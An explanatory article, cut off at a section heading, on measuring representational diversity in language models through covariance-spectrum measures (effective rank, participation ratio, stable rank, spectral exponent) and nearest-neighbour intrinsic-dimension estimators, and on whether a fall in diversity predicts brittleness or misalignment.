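# Representational diversity in AI models: how to measure it and whether losing it predicts brittleness or misalignment

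## What representational diversity means and why one might preserve it

Representational diversity is the number of independent directions that an AI model's internal activations use across a stated set of inputs. Researchers estimate it from the statistics of the activations, without looking at the text or pictures the model produces. It interests them partly because it carries some information that the loss curve lacks. The loss, which developers watch during training, is a score for how badly the model predicts its training data, and in a healthy run it falls more or less steadily. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the number of directions in use rises and falls over the same period. Researchers disagree about whether this additional information warns of anything.

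### From activations to a cloud of points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. In a model with eight billion parameters, the list typically has about four thousand entries. The whole list is a vector, and this vector is the token's representation at that layer. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so ten thousand inputs give a cloud of ten thousand points.

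To describe the cloud, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the model and stacks the vectors into a matrix F, with one row per input and one column per dimension. Li and colleagues take one row from each text, the last layer's representation of the last token, because the model predicts the next token directly from that vector. They centre the columns on zero and compute

Σ = FᵀF / M,

where M is the number of inputs. This is the covariance matrix. It records how much each coordinate varies and how far each pair of coordinates varies together.

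A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance matrix is for. In a round cloud of points, both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. In a cigar-shaped cloud along the diagonal, both coordinates also have variance 1, but their covariance is 0.9. The clouds look the same if each coordinate is checked separately, but their covariance matrices have different eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the cloud's principal directions. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 for the round cloud, and 1.9 and 0.1 for the cigar, so 95% of the cigar's variance lies along a single axis. The round cloud effectively has two dimensions and the cigar slightly more than one. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, give the same kind of example with three neurons, where the dimensionality is close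 to 1 if the neurons fire nearly in lockstep and 3 if the variance is equal in all directions.

The full list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum, and measures such as effective rank and participation ratio summarize it in one number. These measures don't depend on the size of the cloud, since shrinking the cigar to a tenth of its length and width leaves the eigenvalue shares at 95% and 5%. The clouds of real language models are never round. Li and colleagues found a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. "Representation collapse" is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, such as the same model earlier in training.

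The cloud changes shape during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Everything after that is post-training, and three methods matter most for the evidence on diversity. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on curated instructions paired with good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as preferred, and shifts probability from the worse response toward the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward when they pass a check, for instance when a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

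### Three meanings of diversity

"Diversity" also refers to variety in a model's outputs and to differences between models. People regularly cite evidence about these in arguments about what happens inside a single model, where it may not apply.

Output variety is the range of answers a model gives when asked the same open question many times. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, report that alignment reduces language models' "conceptual diversity", which they measured from the models' answers rather than their internal representations. To test whether a model could stand in for a population of human subjects, they simulated such populations by raising the sampling temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more likely) or by putting a different context before each question. Each simulated subject twice named the colour it most associated with each of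 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The metric compares the difference between one subject's two answers with the differences between subjects. These differences are the same size if the subjects are interchangeable, but answers vary more between subjects if each has its own associations. Human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored lower.

In a second task, Murthy and colleagues asked which of two animals, or two politicians, was more like a third, and estimated the chance that the population held more than one concept of each. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had more training on preferences, from people or from another AI, and it generally scored lower on both tasks. The Gemma pair was an exception when temperature supplied the variation, and a few models without preference training reached the human level on the similarity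 task. The colour results exclude two of the ten models because they gave too many invalid answers, which leaves only three complete pairs.

Even in outputs, the drop in diversity after alignment may be fairly benign. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of it to two changes: aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they combine several of the base model's answers into one longer response.

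Preference training is not the only source of narrowing. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared three open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with the text each had learned from. They had each model continue prefixes of three to five tokens for two to four tokens, then compared the diversity of the results with that of the continuations in the training text. Their measure is conditional entropy, which is the entropy of prefixes and continuations together minus the entropy of the prefixes alone. It captures the variety that the prefix does not explain, and its exponential can be interpreted as an effective number of distinguishable outputs. For OLMo, this number was about 339 for the training text, 219 for the model when it always chose the most probable token, and 297 when it sampled from its full distribution. The other two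 models also scored below their training text under every sampling rule, and all three scored below it on continuations of up to 64 tokens.

The eigenvalues used to compute this entropy describe similarities among pieces of text, based on vectors from separate embedding models (networks that turn a text into a single vector). The entropy therefore doesn't measure OLMo's representations, although its formula is much the same as the one for effective rank. The jump from 219 to 297 came from changing only the sampling rule. OLMo's weights were identical in both conditions, so its representations of a fixed set of inputs would be identical too.

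Output variety may even fall while a model's representations spread over more internal directions. The five preference-trained models studied by Murthy and colleagues, three of which had gone through DPO, generally lost output variety. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose steadily during DPO, but they used a different model, so the contrast is only a hint. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner toy case, in which two small networks draw the same picture of a skull but have radically different internal organisation. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient training.

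Diversity between models is a property of a population of systems. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues examined more than 70 language models on open-ended questions and reported that single models repeat themselves and different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the evidence is weaker than it looked. They collected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the similarity threshold that the earlier paper treated as convergence. The earlier paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains.

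Their reanalysis also shows that answers with little spread can still score as diverse on other measures. Among twelve topics for metaphors, the answers about time were some of the most tightly clustered, with 80.5% comparing time to a river. But they were also among the most diverse by effective rank and participation ratio, because the little variation they had was in many directions.

One can also compare the representations of different models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider and deeper networks score as more similar by chance alone. After correcting for this, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, though models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. *From Plato to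 Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to the different criteria of alignment that each study applied. Similarity between models doesn't measure how many directions each model uses, since ten copies of one model would agree perfectly whether that model used few directions or many.

### The case for keeping directions open

Most arguments for preserving representational diversity concern what a model may need later. Later layers and new classifiers trained on top of a model often use a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates. A weighted sum can pick up very little along the cigar's short axis, so if a new task depends on that axis, the model has to rebuild it. Elmoznino and Bonner argue that more directions allow more possible readouts in vision networks, and they found that networks with higher dimensionality tended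 to be better at learning new categories of images. In language models, the concern is plasticity, which is how readily a trained model learns a new task within a fixed training budget.

Preserving diversity may also help a model handle unfamiliar inputs, since a direction that barely varies on ordinary text may be important for processing an unusual one. Small directions also carry useful information. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions of Pythia-1B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they deleted those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.849.

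Kumar and colleagues worry about unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. They suspect that ordinary training splits one concept into disconnected copies, so that a model might do arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems. Where training examples are sparse, such a model would fail to apply a principle it had learned elsewhere. Their evidence for this hypothesis comes from networks that each draw a single image. The hypothesis also complicates measuring diversity by counting directions, because redundant copies of one concept could each take up a direction, and the count would then rise as the model's internal organisation got worse.

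The most important safety argument for preserving representational diversity is that models may need it to make value distinctions, such as between harmful and harmless requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* examines models that refuse harmful requests in English but comply in languages with little training data. It attributes this failure to the representations of harmful and harmless prompts being too close together in those languages. If training flattened the axis that separates them, later layers would have trouble telling them apart. A single measure of overall diversity could miss this loss, because the axis may be one among thousands and losing it would hardly change the total.

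### The case that a fall is progress

Against all this stands a respectable view of learning as compression. A JPEG file is useful because it drops colour variation that people hardly notice, and Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that language models learn in a similar way. They work with the information bottleneck, a theory in which the best representation Z of an input X, for the purpose of predicting Y, is the one that minimises

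I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term is the information the representation keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the text that follows. The constant β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is near zero, the best representation maps every input to the same point, and as β grows large, the representation keeps everything.

Conklin and colleagues found that the representations in OLMo2 7B first expanded during pretraining, then slowly compressed toward the theoretical optimum. Across six families of models, those closer to the optimum tended to score better on six benchmarks. On this account, a well-trained model should lose diversity late in training. However, Conklin and colleagues estimate information from how representations spread over random reference points on a sphere, so the compression they measure does not necessarily mean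 fewer directions in the covariance spectrum. They also acknowledge earlier work on smaller networks that found generalisation does not necessarily require compression.

Some evidence from brains supports the same view. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two macaques learned to combine colour and shape to predict a reward, and the dimensionality of their prefrontal activity fell as they learned. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* discusses a middle position, in which neural populations may settle on a spectrum that balances expressivity, which favours many directions, against robustness to noise, which favours few. If AI models face the same trade-off, anyone who recommends preserving diversity also needs to say how much to preserve.

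### A testable form of the hypothesis

The same observation has opposite interpretations under the two cases, so reporting only that a model "lost diversity" doesn't show which is right. The hypothesis can be tested by checking whether a fall in a specified diversity measure, computed on a fixed probe corpus, predicts later failure better than the model's loss or benchmark scores do.

A researcher has to name the measure because different measures can rank the same data in opposite orders, as they did for the metaphors about time, and has to state the layer for a similar reason. The probe corpus is the set of inputs on which the researcher measures every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training). It has to stay fixed because changing the texts can reshape the cloud even when the model stays the same. The word "later" rules out explanations devised after the trouble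 has appeared.

Failure here means brittleness or misalignment, which may have little to do with each other. Brittleness is a loss of performance under changed inputs, adversarial inputs or further training. Misalignment is behaviour that pursues aims or shows values that the developers did not intend. A diversity measure could predict brittleness but be useless for predicting misalignment. The harder requirement is that it improve on predictions from loss and benchmark scores, which developers already have. If diversity falls only when the loss jumps, there is no need to measure it.

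Li and colleagues associate SFT and DPO with rising effective rank and with worse performance on data unlike the fine-tuning set, so in this case brittleness accompanied a gain in diversity. They describe their findings as "primarily correlational". A measure can be a useful warning of failure even if what it tracks doesn't cause the failure, but the case for preserving diversity rests on the stronger claim that models fail because they have lost representational directions. Testing that claim requires comparing failures between two training runs that differ only in whether those directions are preserved.

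## Measures computed from the covariance spectrum

Most measures of representational diversity start from the covariance spectrum, the list of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d for a layer of width d. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its variance share,

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d),

and the measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to large and small shares. A cloud with only four directions is enough to pull them apart. Let its shares be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Depending on the measure, this cloud has 4, 3.36, 2.91 or 2 dimensions, and none of these answers is a mistake.

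### Exact rank

The exact rank of a covariance matrix is the number of its eigenvalues above zero. It ranges from 0, when every input produces the same vector, to d. The example has an exact rank of 4.

The exact rank is nearly useless on real data because it counts a direction in full whether that direction holds half of the variance or a billionth of it. Noise and rounding error give every direction some variance. If rounding error added a tiny variance in a thousand more directions, the example's rank would jump from 4 to 1,004, although the cloud would hardly change.

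*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) describes a common fix, which is to count only the directions whose singular values exceed a small threshold. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues when the data are centred. In single-precision arithmetic, the threshold is typically the largest singular value times the longer side of the data matrix times 10⁻⁷. With 25,600 inputs, the number the paper uses in practice, a direction counts if its singular value is above about 0.26% of the largest one. This removes rounding error, but a direction that reflects noise above the threshold still counts as much as any other.

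Even on clean data, the exact rank doesn't describe the shape of the cloud. The round and cigar-shaped clouds in the two-dimensional example both have rank 2. A covariance matrix can have nonzero variance in many directions and still behave like a much lower-dimensional object, so *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) reports other measures besides the rank.

### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly. Some signal-processing problems require finding the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank, and gradient descent cannot minimise a whole number. Their solution was to take the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

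effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The entropy is zero when one direction holds all the variance and highest when the shares are equal, so the effective rank ranges from 1 to the exact rank. In the example, the entropy is 1.213 and the effective rank is its exponential, 3.36. The cloud is therefore about as diverse as one with its variance spread equally over 3.36 directions. The cigar has an effective rank of 1.22.

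Effective rank is sensitive to the tail of the spectrum, the long run of small eigenvalues at its end, because directions with little variance contribute disproportionately to the entropy. In the example, each of the two smallest directions holds a quarter as much variance as the largest but contributes three quarters as much entropy. Per unit of variance, a direction with 0.1% of the variance contributes about ten times as much entropy as one with 50%.

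Roy and Vetterli also interpret the number using a 1960 result of Campbell's. Each vector from the example cloud has four coefficients, one for each principal direction. Drawing R vectors independently and multiplying one coefficient from each, in every combination, gives a product with 4ᴿ coefficients, most of them tiny. As R grows, the number of coefficients needed to reproduce the product with vanishing error grows like 3.36ᴿ, so on average only 3.36 of the four coefficients per vector are significant.

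### Participation ratio

The participation ratio has the same purpose, but it squares the eigenvalues:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The squared shares in the example add up to 0.344, which gives a participation ratio of 2.91. It again ranges from 1 to the exact rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on the rank, because when one of n equal eigenvalues shrinks slightly, the participation ratio falls to a value between n − 1 and n.

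*Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper about the structure of conscious experience, traces the formula to condensed matter physics, where physicists use its reciprocal to tell whether a quantum state extends over a whole system or is concentrated on a few sites. The paper also rewrites the participation ratio as the rank divided by 1 + v, where v is the variance of the nonzero eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean, so more uneven eigenvalues give a lower ratio. In the example, the rank is 4 and v is 0.375, so the participation ratio is 4 / 1.375, or 2.91.

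The participation ratio depends on the sum of squared variance shares, to which small directions add very little. A direction with 0.1% of the variance adds only a millionth. If one direction holds half the variance, it adds 0.25, so the participation ratio cannot exceed 4 however many other directions there are. Effective rank has no such limit, and would be 63 if the other half of the variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions.

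The participation ratio also takes little computation, because it doesn't require calculating the individual eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all its entries.

### Stable rank and the 95% count

Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

stable rank = Σ λᵢ / λ₁ = 1 / p₁.

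Stable rank also runs from 1 to the exact rank, and in the example it is 2. It depends only on the largest share of the variance, so the rest could lie along one other direction or a thousand without changing the result. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), a paper on training language representations, calls stable rank less sensitive to outlying singular values than effective rank. That is true for stray small values, but stable rank is more sensitive to an unusually large one because it depends entirely on the largest value.

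Another common measure is the number of components needed to hold 95% of the variance, which is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ reaches 0.95. The running totals in the example are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so the count is 4. The count is a whole number between 1 and the exact rank. Variance can move between components without changing the count as long as the running total still first reaches 0.95 at the same k, but a tiny shift that changes where this happens can change the count a lot.

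The choice of 95% is also a convention with little justification, and an 80% threshold would give a count of 3 in the example. In *Effective Dimensionality* (2020), a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice describes such rules as often arbitrary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, instead fix the number of directions at 1, 8 or 32 and report the share of variance those directions account for, which changes smoothly.

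### One family, different weights

Del Giudice shows that effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank come from a single family of entropies, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Ecologists have long used the same family to estimate the effective number of species in a community. It can be written as

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where a higher order q gives more weight to the large shares. Order 0 gives the exact rank, the limit at order 1 gives effective rank, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit at infinity gives stable rank. The result can only fall as q rises. For any spectrum, therefore, stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most effective rank, which is at most the exact rank. All four agree when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

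The gaps between them grow as the spectrum becomes less even:

| Variance shares | Exact rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | 95% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 (the example) | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 | 2.00 | 4 |
| The example with 90% of the variance, and 100 faint directions sharing 10% | 104 | 6.54 | 3.59 | 2.22 | 54 |
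| The example after its largest variance triples | 4 | 2.28 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 4 |

Stable rank stays at 2 through the first three rows. Del Giudice, who makes a very similar comparison, considers it too insensitive for most practical purposes. Adding the faint directions nearly doubles the effective rank but raises the participation ratio by less than a quarter. Adding them also raises the 95% count from 4 to 54, but the count stays at 54 when the largest direction's share of the variance rises to three quarters.

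### The spectral exponent

The spectral exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. It assumes that the spectrum roughly follows a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

which appears as a straight line with slope −α when both the eigenvalue and its index are on logarithmic scales. To estimate α, a researcher fits a line to that plot. A flat spectrum has an exponent of 0, and there is no upper limit. The exponent runs in the opposite direction to the other measures, since a larger α means that variance is more concentrated. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, proposed it as a way to assess representations without training a classifier on top of them.

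Unlike the measures in the table, α depends on which part of the spectrum the researcher fits. In the example, fitting all four eigenvalues gives 1.08, fitting the first three gives 1.23, and fitting the last three gives 1.05. Four points are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of range still affects α when there are more.

### The name RankMe

Garrido and colleagues applied Roy and Vetterli's effective rank to image models and called it RankMe. They normalise the singular values of the matrix of vectors, so their shares are σᵢ / Σ σⱼ. Li and colleagues use the same name for their measurements of language models, but they normalise the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They also write those eigenvalues as σ, which Garrido and colleagues use for singular values, so the two formulas look almost identical.

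The eigenvalue and singular-value conventions can give quite different effective ranks. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so normalising them gives more even shares. The example's shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 become about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, and the effective rank rises from 3.36 to 3.83. The difference is far greater in a wide layer. If 1,000 eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1, the effective rank is about 180 by the eigenvalue convention and about 790 by the singular-value convention.

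The two conventions can rank models in opposite orders. A cloud with its variance split equally among four directions has an effective rank of 4 under both. A cloud with 85% of its variance along one direction and 1% along each of fifteen others has an effective rank of 2.3 by eigenvalues, which makes it less diverse than the first cloud, but 10.4 by singular values, which makes it much more diverse.

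Both conventions follow from Roy and Vetterli's definition, which is based on singular values and applies to any matrix. The definition gives Garrido and colleagues' RankMe when applied to the matrix of representations, and Li and colleagues' version when applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli's own illustration uses a covariance matrix, for two strongly correlated variables. The eigenvalue version also better fits the interpretation in terms of significant coefficients, because that argument concerns vectors whose variances are the quantities being normalised, and the variances of a model's representations are the eigenvalues, not their square roots. Here, "effective rank" alone therefore means the eigenvalue version.

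Recent papers still use "effective rank" for different measures. *Predict and Reconstruct* normalises singular values, while *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) normalises eigenvalues. *Differential Functionalism* uses the term to mean the participation ratio. A reader who doesn't check the formula could expect 3.83, 3.36 or 2.91 for the same four directions.

Papers also differ in how they define and name stable rank. The standard formula divides the sum of the squared singular values of the data matrix by the largest squared singular value. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies that formula to the covariance matrix, which squares the eigenvalues and gives 1.375 for the example instead of 2. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* uses the standard formula but calls the result an "effective-dimension summary". Comparing numbers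 from different papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

### How the measures respond to shape and width

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested several of these measures on artificial spectra, which let them vary one property at a time. They generated power-law spectra for widths from 100 to 5,000 and exponents from −2 to 2. For each spectrum they computed RankMe (which they define with singular values), stable rank (which they call NE Sum) and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one). They did not include the participation ratio.

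A negative exponent gives a rising sequence of eigenvalues, which Arputharaj and colleagues then sort into decreasing order. With an exponent of −1 and a width of 4, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 4, 3, 2 and 1. At larger widths, this produces a long, nearly flat stretch with a sharp drop at the end. They included such spectra because real vision models about 1,000 dimensions wide had similar ones. Language models seem to be different, since Li and colleagues found a few large eigenvalues and a long tail, which corresponds to a positive exponent.

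RankMe and stable rank both peak when the spectrum is flat, but near that peak stable rank changes steeply while RankMe barely changes. If a flat spectrum of 1,000 directions tilts slightly, to α = 0.1, stable rank falls from 1,000 to about 557. Effective rank is still about 994, and the singular-value version is even closer to 1,000. For a fixed number of directions, stable rank depends only on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average, which rises sharply even with a slight tilt. The other two measures depend on all the shares, which as a whole remain nearly equal.

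The condition number has the opposite weakness. It is uninformative when the spectrum is nearly flat and changes most when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that no single spectral measure is equally sensitive across all the spectrum shapes that occur in practice.

Width is a bigger problem, because RankMe and stable rank both tend to be larger in wider layers. Dividing by the width d gives the fraction of available directions in use. Arputharaj and colleagues found that this correction works when the exponent is zero or below, because both measures then grow in proportion to width. When the exponent is positive, they grow more slowly than width, so dividing by d overcorrects and wider layers score lower even with the same exponent.

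For α = 1, widening a layer from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions has the following effect:

| Measure | Width 1,000 | Width 4,000 | Divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 180 | 425 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 48 | 0.034 → 0.012 |
| Stable rank | 7.5 | 8.9 | 0.0075 → 0.0022 |

The wider layer looks more diverse without the division and less diverse with it, even though the exponent was the same in both cases. A correction for width would have to depend on the shape of the spectrum, which is what the researcher set out to measure. Dividing by width is harmless within a single training run because the width never changes. Liu and colleagues, for example, divide effective rank by width and use the result mainly to track a model across post-training stages.

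Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They varied the width of the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that usually contains most of its parameters, and measured the covariance of the activations inside them. Effective rank, which they call soft rank, grew almost in proportion to width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio, which they call hard rank, grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60 and much noisier fits. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a network mostly adds low-variance directions, while the number of high-variance directions saturates early.

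That description fits the numbers but may overstate the change. Wider networks may just extend the same spectrum, without distributing variance among their leading directions differently. If a spectrum with α fixed at 0.75 is extended from 512 directions to 4,096, its effective rank grows with an exponent of about 0.88 and its participation ratio with an exponent of about 0.57, close to what Jha and Reagen measured.

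### Why the fitted exponent depends on the range

α describes the shape of the spectrum, so for an exact power law it doesn't change with the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues point out that effective rank does change, which makes α seem better suited to comparing models of different widths. But real spectra bend, so the fitted α depends on where the fit starts and stops.

The logarithmic scale makes the fit more sensitive to noise. In a spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues, indices 100 to 1,000 take up only the last third of the horizontal axis but contain about 90% of the points. An ordinary least-squares fit therefore depends mostly on the small eigenvalues, which are the most exposed to noise. Leaving out the end of the spectrum reduces this problem, and leaving out the beginning keeps a few dominant directions from distorting the slope, but no theory determines where to cut.

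For their main results, Arputharaj and colleagues fitted α from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the width. They then repeated the analysis with other ranges to test whether α kept the same correlation with classification accuracy across 260 vision models. Stopping at 80% of the width made almost no difference. On a dataset of flower photographs, however, steeper spectra went with better accuracy under the original range (a correlation of +0.32) but with worse accuracy when the fit stopped at half the width (−0.29). Both correlations were statistically significant.

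It is not entirely clear which end of the spectrum caused the reversal. The paper's text attributes it to the largest eigenvalues and describes the shorter range as starting from the first one, but the table has that range starting from the tenth. If the table is right, leaving out the second half must have caused the reversal. The largest eigenvalues also seem to matter, since fitting the entire spectrum lowered the correlation to −0.03. Anyone who reports α should therefore give the range they fitted and check whether the conclusion holds for a different one.

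### Which two measures to report

The most informative pair of measures is effective rank, which is computed from eigenvalue shares, and the participation ratio. Liu and colleagues report both because effective rank is sensitive to the tail of the spectrum and the participation ratio emphasises the dominant directions, and Jha and Reagen do so for much the same reason.

There is a case for reporting only one of effective rank and the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that they give similar characterisations of dimensionality, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that they often agree qualitatively. There are also reasonable grounds for choosing between them. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio where a more conservative estimate is appropriate. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates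 how many independent signals a set of AI benchmarks provides, prefers the participation ratio because an overestimate would create false confidence in the breadth of the benchmarks.

For tracking a model over time, though, the useful cases are those where the two measures differ. Schaeffer and colleagues expect them to diverge when the spectrum has a heavy tail, as language models' spectra do. If the 104-direction cloud in the first table lost its low-variance directions, effective rank would fall by almost half and the participation ratio by only a fifth. If the largest variance in the four-direction example tripled, the participation ratio would fall by 41% and effective rank by 32%. A much steeper fall in effective rank therefore suggests that the model is losing low-variance directions, while a steeper fall in the participation ratio suggests that variance is concentrating in a few directions.

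Each measure also compensates for a weakness in the other. Noise spread thinly over many directions can raise the effective rank but hardly affects the participation ratio. A single outlier direction can keep the participation ratio low even while the rest of the cloud changes a great deal. Jha and Reagen also combine the two measures into a single index with a harmonic mean, but this index doesn't show which one changed. Liu and colleagues use a combined index for plotting and check their main claims against the separate measures, which seems better.

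Stable rank adds little to this pair because it depends on one eigenvalue. The exponent is a useful supplement if the spectrum is close to a straight line over the stated range. Any reported value needs the formula, the layer's width and the number of inputs beside it, because small samples bias the estimates. Publishing the eigenvalues, a few thousand numbers per layer, is better still because it lets others compute whichever version of "effective rank" they want.

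## Measures computed from distances, neighbours and learned features

Measures computed from the covariance spectrum count straight directions, so they can give a very high number for data with a simple but curved shape. Suppose a model represents the time of day as an angle θ and maps it to the cosines and sines of K frequencies:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos Kθ, sin Kθ).

All the points lie on a closed curve, and the angle alone locates each one, so the intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally) is 1. But if the angles are evenly spaced, every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix then has 2K equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank all equal 2K, which is 100 for 50 frequencies.

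Dimension estimates from the spectrum can also be too low. The cigar-shaped cloud with 95% of its variance along one axis has a participation ratio of 1.1, although locating a point in it takes two coordinates.

For some purposes, 100 is the more useful answer for the curve. A linear readout of those 100 coordinates can produce a signal that peaks sharply at noon, while a linear readout of the plain circle (K = 1) can only produce one slow wave per day. But 100 is not the number of things that vary in the data.

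### The TwoNN estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), a popular way to estimate intrinsic dimension, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to its second nearest.

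The distribution of μ depends on the dimension d because the volume of a ball of radius r grows as rᵈ. Facco and colleagues assume that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. The volume of the ball that reaches the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours are then independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The shell's volume divided by the ball's is μᵈ − 1, and the density cancels out of this ratio. It follows that the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

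F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d),

which rearranges to

d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ.

To estimate the dimension, a researcher sorts the N observed ratios and assigns F = i/N to the i-th smallest. Plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can badly distort the slope.

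The formula implies that in d dimensions, the median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 2^(1/d). This ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

TwoNN works well on curved data because it uses very small neighbourhoods. It estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions) and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. It was less accurate on a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme values, estimating 6.05 before trimming and 22.16 after. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates TwoNN a top performer among methods that assume the data are locally flat. However, it needs enough points. On the curve with 50 frequencies, a few thousand points would give an estimate close to 1, but with only twenty points, almost all the distances would be similar and the estimate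 would be far too high.

More points can also make the estimate worse if the data are noisy. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. In samples of about 1,000 points, neighbours were much farther apart than the width of the noise, and TwoNN correctly gave a dimension of 2. In larger samples the neighbours were closer together, so the noise affected their distances and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, the estimate reached a plateau of 13.4 in subsamples of 300 to 500 images. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a variant called Gride, which uses more distant neighbours. Gride is more robust to noise than TwoNN and shows how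 the estimate changes with scale.

High dimension is a more serious problem for language models. The median ratio is 1.007 in 100 dimensions and 1.003 in 200, so a small violation of the constant-density assumption can greatly change the estimate. Arputharaj and colleagues note that TwoNN moderately underestimates dimensions above about 20. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) offers an alternative that needs only the average of a function of the ratios, not their full distribution, but researchers have to tune it to the sample size. The estimates also depend on the choice of inputs, and *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026)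 calls input diversity an overlooked source of variation.

### Whether TwoNN measures intrinsic dimension in a real model

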